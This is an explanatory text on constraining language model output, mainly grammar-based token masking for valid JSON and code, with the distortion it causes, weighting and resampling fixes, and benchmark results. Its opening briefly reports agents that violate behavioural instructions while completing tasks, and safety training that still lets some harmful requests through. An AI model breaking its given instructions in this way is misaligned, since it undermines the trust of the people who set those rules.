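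Models that act as agents also break rules, even when they complete the task. *MultiVerse*, a November 2026 test of models including GPT-6 Astra, added instructions about behaviour to tasks that a reference model could complete without them. Of the failed attempts, 30.6% reached the right result and gave an acceptable final answer but violated an instruction along the way.

More training doesn't always make a model meet all its constraints. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned models on planning problems for electricity grids, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The answers were in the right format more often, but the share of physical constraints they met mostly stayed at 55–60%.

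Training gives no guarantee partly because it usually controls an average. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, therefore gave every training example its own constraint, with its own weight that grows as long as the model violates it. This made the worst violations smaller and rarer but did not eliminate them. Their safety task also requires only that the probability of refusal exceed a threshold on each harmful request, so a model that refuses with probability 0.99 may satisfy every constraint and still comply with one harmful request in a hundred.

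### When a low failure rate is enough

Whether such rates are acceptable depends on how serious a violation is. An editor who wants no commas in a slogan can delete one that slips through. If a program can check the rule, a guarantee takes the least extra computation when the failure rate is low. A model that complies 98% of the time on every prompt needs only 1.02 draws per text on average, so there is little reason to omit the filter. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the same relationship for a sampler that rejects single tokens, which runs faster the better the base model already fits the rule.

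The choice is harder for rules that no program can check reliably, such as a ban on dangerous advice. For these rules, a filter only lowers the failure rate, and training lowers it further. If a model breaks the rule in 2% of its replies and the filter misses 1% of the violations, about one in 5,000 returned replies breaks the rule. If the model breaks it in half of its replies, the same filter leaves violations in about one in 100 returned replies.

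## Valid JSON and code: masking tokens while the model writes

One missing bracket in a model's output can make a program that reads it fail. Such output is usually written in JSON, which stores data as named fields, as in {"drug": "aspirin", "dose_mg": 75}. A *JSON Schema* specifies which fields an output must have and what type of value each may hold. Many errors are detectable as soon as the model picks the wrong token, so software can prevent them instead of checking each finished text and discarding the invalid ones. *Constrained decoding* does this by working out, at every step, which tokens can still lead to a valid text and giving all others probability zero.

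### From a schema to a list of legal tokens

The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the valid texts. It then compiles the grammar into an automaton, a machine whose state records what may come next. For each new token, the model computes its logits as usual, and the automaton's state determines which tokens are legal. The software masks the others by setting their logits to minus infinity, so the softmax divides all the probability among the legal tokens. The sampler draws one of them, and the automaton moves to its next state.

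The list of allowed tokens has to change with every token the model writes. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a schema with a single numeric field called "value". An opening brace is allowed at the start, but not after the model has written `{"val`.

A finite-state machine is enough for simple schemas, but it can't match brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it has a fixed number of states and would need a separate one for every depth. OpenAI therefore uses context-free grammars, whose automata also have a stack for recording open brackets. This allows recursive schemas, such as a web page made of boxes that can contain other boxes.

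Much of the engineering difficulty arises because a model's tokens rarely match the units of the grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small formal language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. If a model writes "b" and "v" as separate tokens, all three operators are still possible, so the software has to track progress within words as well as between them. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that existing methods took tens of minutes to prepare common grammars for a given vocabulary, and presents one that is about 18 times faster.

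### Compliance, coverage and speed

OpenAI introduced masking for JSON Schemas in August 2024 and published compliance rates on its own test of complex schemas. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored under 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand complicated schemas, reached 93%. As with other rules, training did not eliminate every failure, and at that rate a service with 1,000 requests a day would still have had 70 unusable replies. With masking, the same model scored 100%.

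OpenAI listed several exceptions to the guarantee, including when the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches the length limit before closing the last bracket. The service accepted only part of the JSON Schema language. A new schema also delayed the first reply, typically by less than ten seconds but by up to a minute if the schema was complex.

In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much these restrictions matter. They collected nearly 10,000 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested four open-source masking programs and OpenAI's and Google's services. The table shows the share of all schemas for which each system produced a valid output. The medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500.

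| System | Function calls | Medium GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

The first five rows use a Llama model with only one billion parameters, so they aren't directly comparable with the last two. OpenAI's low figures come mainly from schemas that it rejected. It accepted 13% of the medium schemas, and its output complied with 92% of those. Outlines did worse than no masking on the larger schemas, mostly because it exceeded the 40-second time limit.

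A masking program can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. On an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let some invalid output through in 38. Guidance did so in one, but in 25 categories it failed to process at least one schema. A developer who needs a guarantee is better off with a program that rejects schemas it can't enforce, because an error message is easier to handle than an invalid file.

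Masking can be faster than ordinary decoding. On the medium schemas, the median time per token was 17 milliseconds without masking, 8 with Guidance, 29 with llama.cpp and 47 with Outlines. Guidance saves time when the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field name, by inserting it without generating it token by token. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that finds all legal tokens in one pass over the automaton's stack. It is nearly as fast as unconstrained decoding, but each grammar needs preparation, which is worthwhile only if the developer uses the grammar often enough.

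Newer models follow schemas much better than the small Llama model did. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 returned JSON that matched the schema 99.3% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 93.9%.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

In 2024, Tam and colleagues found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format. Will Kurt, of the company behind Outlines, replied that the prompts and schemas were badly designed. Geng and colleagues describe how masking could cause errors. In their example, a model is about to write "89,000", but the mask blocks the comma because the schema forbids it. The model, now in an unfamiliar position, adds an extra zero and produces 890000.

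They then ran three of the disputed tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model had to join the last letters of several names, track objects that people swap, and solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

| Masking program | Last letters | Swapped objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
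| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

Masking never lowered accuracy here. Some of the gain may come from correct answers that would otherwise have been in the wrong format. The four programs enforced the same format but differed by up to three points, so implementation details matter about as much as masking itself.

The schema in this test put a reasoning field before the answer field. Because a model writes from left to right, it could work through the problem before answering. A schema with only an answer field would have prevented this, and these results don't rule out harm from such a schema. OpenAI's examples also put the reasoning steps before the answer. The practical conclusion for developers is to leave room for reasoning in the schema.

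### Why masking distorts the distribution

Even a perfect mask changes how often the model produces each valid text. Suppose an unmasked model starts with X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time. It then reaches a valid ending 10% of the time after X and every time after Y.

| Opening | Base probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Conditioned on validity | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
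| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Discarding invalid texts would give the filtered distribution, in which Y is slightly more common than X. Masking leaves the probability of X at 0.9 and Y at 0.1, because both openings can lead to a valid text. After X, it forces the ending that had a probability of only 0.1 under the model.

The sampler can correct the first choice by using the exact rule for steering tokens by predicted reward. With a yes-or-no reward, the factor for a beginning s is c(s), the probability that the base model's own continuation of s will be valid. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masking replaces every nonzero c(s) with 1, however small.

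They demonstrated the effect by prompting the model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Without constraints, about 90% of its outputs were correct. They then imposed a grammar that allows 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the only legal string was 00000.

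The problem remains with *speculative decoding*, in which a fast model drafts tokens for a larger one to verify. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends Park and colleagues' observation to grammar-constrained speculative decoding.

The distortion depends on how much c differs between the legal tokens. If training raised the chance of a valid ending after X from 10% to 95%, conditioning would give X a probability of 0.895, close to the 0.9 from masking. Training a model on a format can therefore help even when a mask already guarantees that format.

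### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Park and colleagues' algorithm, *adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures* (ASAp), estimates c from the texts it has already generated. It starts with c = 1 for every legal beginning, so the first text is an ordinary masked sample. The algorithm then works backwards through this text, revising c at each position. The new estimate is the sum of the base probabilities of the legal next tokens, each multiplied by the current estimate of c for the text including that token. The next sample uses the revised estimates.

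If the first text in the example opens with X, the algorithm finds that only a tenth of the probability after X was on legal continuations and lowers c for X to 0.1. The second text then opens with X 47% of the time, which is the correct rate. If the first text opens with Y, the algorithm gets no information about X, so the second text has the same distortion as the first.

Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of samples grows. But convergence can be very slow for long texts, because each text soon reaches a prefix that the algorithm has never seen, where c is still 1 and the method is the same as plain masking.

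*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes masking and ASAp as two extremes of one algorithm. When the model picks an illegal token, masking goes back one token, while ASAp goes back to the start. The paper proposes a compromise that goes back a random distance, usually to a recent token the model was uncertain about.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor of c in advance. For each grammar, their method, SHIM, generates 1,000 texts without a mask and records which are valid. It then trains a small network or a logistic regression to predict validity from the automaton's state and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this prediction to the token's logit. It also applies the mask, so a bad prediction can distort the distribution but can't produce an invalid text.

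On database queries and a set of small formal languages, SHIM's KL divergence from the filtered distribution was about a fourth or a fifth of masking's, and SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking and, with the number of samples it had, ended further from that distribution than masking did. SHIM's weakness is that the automaton's state leaves out most of what the model has written, so two beginnings with the same state get nearly the same correction even though they can have very different chances of a valid ending.

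### Weighting several texts at once

A sampler can also correct the distortion without predicting c. Let L(s) be the total base probability of the legal tokens after s. At each step, masking divides the legal tokens' probabilities by L(s), so the probability of a masked text is its base probability divided by the product of the L values at every step. Weighting each text by that product cancels the distortion. In the example, a text that opens with X gets a weight of 0.1 and one that opens with Y gets 1.

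*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed applying such weights while the texts are still unfinished. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) developed the method for code. Its sampler runs sequential Monte Carlo on a population of partial texts. It draws each new token under the mask and multiplies the text's weight by L. If a slower checker is available, it also multiplies the weight by the ratio of the checker's score after the new token to its score before. As usual, it redraws the population when a few texts hold most of the weight.

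Suppose nine of ten texts open with X and one with Y. After the second token, the nine have a combined weight of 0.9 and the one has a weight of 1, so a text drawn by weight opens with Y 53% of the time, which is the correct share. Other draws give less accurate results. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten texts opens with Y, and then weighting cannot produce one. Averaged over all possible draws, the sampler returns Y 40% of the time. This is much closer to 53% than masking's 10%, but getting closer would take more texts. The number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the masked distribution and the target.

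The weights also change late, because L drops only once the legal tokens have become unlikely. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proposed training a network to predict which unfinished texts will end well. Loula and colleagues avoid this training, which takes substantial resources and is specific to each problem, and use ordinary programs as the slower checkers. For Python, the checker runs the completed statements on a test case and looks for errors. For SQL database queries, it checks that each column belongs to the table in question. For goal inference, where the model translates a description of a planning problem into a formal goal, it simulates the plan. For molecules, it tests whether the unfinished formula is chemically possible.

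The table shows accuracy with ten texts per problem, except for molecules, where it shows a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1. The Python task had no mask because the model's syntax was already reliable.

| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3% | 0.13 | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Mask | 8.6% | 0.19 | – | 55.9% |
| Mask and weights | 8.3% | 0.23 | – | 59.7% |
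| Mask, weights and slower checker | 25.7% | 0.40 | 34.6% | 61.8% |
| The same with redrawing | 41.9% | 0.58 | 40.7% | 62.0% |

Correcting the distortion helped most in SQL, where it added almost four points, and made no difference in goal inference. In the other tasks, most of the improvement came from the slower checkers and from redrawing. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may distort the output less in these tasks than in ordinary prose. The slower checkers rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, partly because some run only at the end of a clause or statement. However, the model has to write ten texts instead of one.

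### Checking only a few tokens

Computing L exactly requires knowing which of perhaps 100,000 tokens are legal. A compiled grammar identifies them quickly, but a checker that runs arbitrary code would have to run once for each token at every step. The sampler in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, by Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, draws a token from the base model and checks only that one. If the token is illegal, the sampler removes it from the vocabulary, renormalises and draws again. The first legal token has exactly the distribution that masking would give, and the sampler typically checks only two or three tokens to find it.

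The sampler still needs L for the weights, and it estimates L by continuing to draw until it finds a second legal token, which may be the same one. If it rejected n tokens in total, and those rejected before the first legal token had a combined probability of ψ, the estimate is

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1).

Suppose that after X the model gives probability 0.1 to one legal token and 0.9 to one illegal token. With probability 0.9, the sampler draws the illegal token first and then the legal one twice, and the estimate is 0.1/2 = 0.05. With probability 0.09, it draws the legal token, then the illegal one, then the legal one again, and the estimate is 1/2. With probability 0.01, it draws the legal token twice, and the estimate is 1. The average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1, which is the true L. Single estimates are often far off, but sequential Monte Carlo only requires them to be right on average.

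Lipkin and colleagues tested the method with Llama models with eight billion parameters. The table gives accuracy, or drug-likeness score for molecules, with seconds per problem in brackets. In the last task, the model writes strings that match a complicated pattern.

| Method | SQL | JSON | Goal inference | Molecules | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53.0% (0.8) | 68.3% (2.4) | 3.2% (1.1) | 0.15 (0.5) | 57.0% (0.10) |
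| One text, illegal tokens rejected | 56.9% (1.1) | 78.1% (3.8) | 18.0% (0.8) | 0.57 (0.6) | 99.3% (0.13) |
| Ten whole texts, invalid ones discarded | 60.0% (2.8) | 84.5% (6.2) | 20.5% (4.6) | 0.54 (2.0) | 78.1% (0.28) |
| Five weighted texts | 60.8% (5.3) | 90.3% (10.5) | 52.8% (2.6) | 0.57 (1.5) | 99.0% (0.36) |

On the pattern task, checking the full vocabulary took 6.9 seconds per string, about 50 times as long as rejecting single tokens, with no gain in accuracy. For SQL, weighting was barely better than discarding invalid texts and took almost twice as long. Weighting helped most in goal inference, where it was faster and far more accurate. It did not help with molecules and patterns, whose checkers accept a beginning only if some valid text starts with it. In the JSON task, the checker can detect some violations only when the text is complete, so a single text can pass every local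 check and still be invalid.

### Rewriting a draft and retraining the model

The methods so far extend a text from left to right. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from a complete draft, which may break the rule. For each position, they compute how likely every token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. They then treat the positions as independent so that they can condition on the rule exactly, using a logical circuit compiled from it. Every text drawn from the resulting distribution follows the rule. Because independence is only an approximation, they draw several texts, weight each by its probability under the real model, and select one at random in proportion to the weights.

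Rewriting the whole draft can help with banned words. If the model has written "He's full of", a mask can block the next word but leaves the insult half finished. Rewriting can turn it into "He's full time employed". Given several attempts at each prompt in a set that tends to elicit toxic replies, Llama3-8B wrote at least one toxic continuation for 38.3% of prompts. Masking a list of offensive words reduced this to 32.4% and rewriting reduced it to 28.0%, with equally fluent text.

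Ahmed and colleagues also report that Llama3-8B with their method solved every Sudoku in a test set, while GPT-4o mini on its own solved 45%. We learn little about language models from this comparison, because a Sudoku normally has only one grid that satisfies the rules, and the circuit enforces the rules regardless of the probabilities the model assigns. Using drafts also takes a lot of computation, because the basic form of the method scores every text that differs from the draft in one token. For a draft of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about a million texts.

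Developers can avoid the extra computation at run time by training the model to work well under its mask. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning and needs no example outputs. A frozen copy of the original model provides the reward, which combines how likely the output is given the input with how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this training raised the accuracy of greedy decoding under a mask by 9.8 points on average. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo, which used ten times as much generation.

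### What software can check in an unfinished text

A mask works best when software can check whether an unfinished text still has a valid completion. This is possible for bracket matching, JSON syntax, the notation for molecules and many text patterns. Other rules can only be checked later. An SQL query names its columns before its tables, so software can't check whether a column belongs to the right table until the query names the table. A Python statement may have to be complete before it can run. A mask also does little to enforce the use of a word such as "amazing", because the word can still come later in almost any text.

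A mask can't enforce truthfulness. Masking and sequential Monte Carlo both require that once a partial text scores zero, every continuation of it also scores zero. Truthfulness doesn't meet this requirement, because "The Earth is flat" is false but can continue into the true sentence "The Earth is flattened slightly at the poles". A grammar also contains no facts against which to check a finished sentence. A second language model can score partial texts, and a sampler can use those scores as weights, but the result is then only as reliable as that model's judgments.

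A valid file can therefore contain wrong data. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the source calls someone a "country music artist" and a model fills in "American country music artist", which passes every schema check. The best models filled in 83.0% of the values correctly from ordinary text, 67.2% from text extracted from document images and 23.7% from long meeting transcripts. The scoring is strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American" and requiring lists to be in the right order. GPT-5.4 almost always matched the schema but got every value right in only 46.9% of its outputs.
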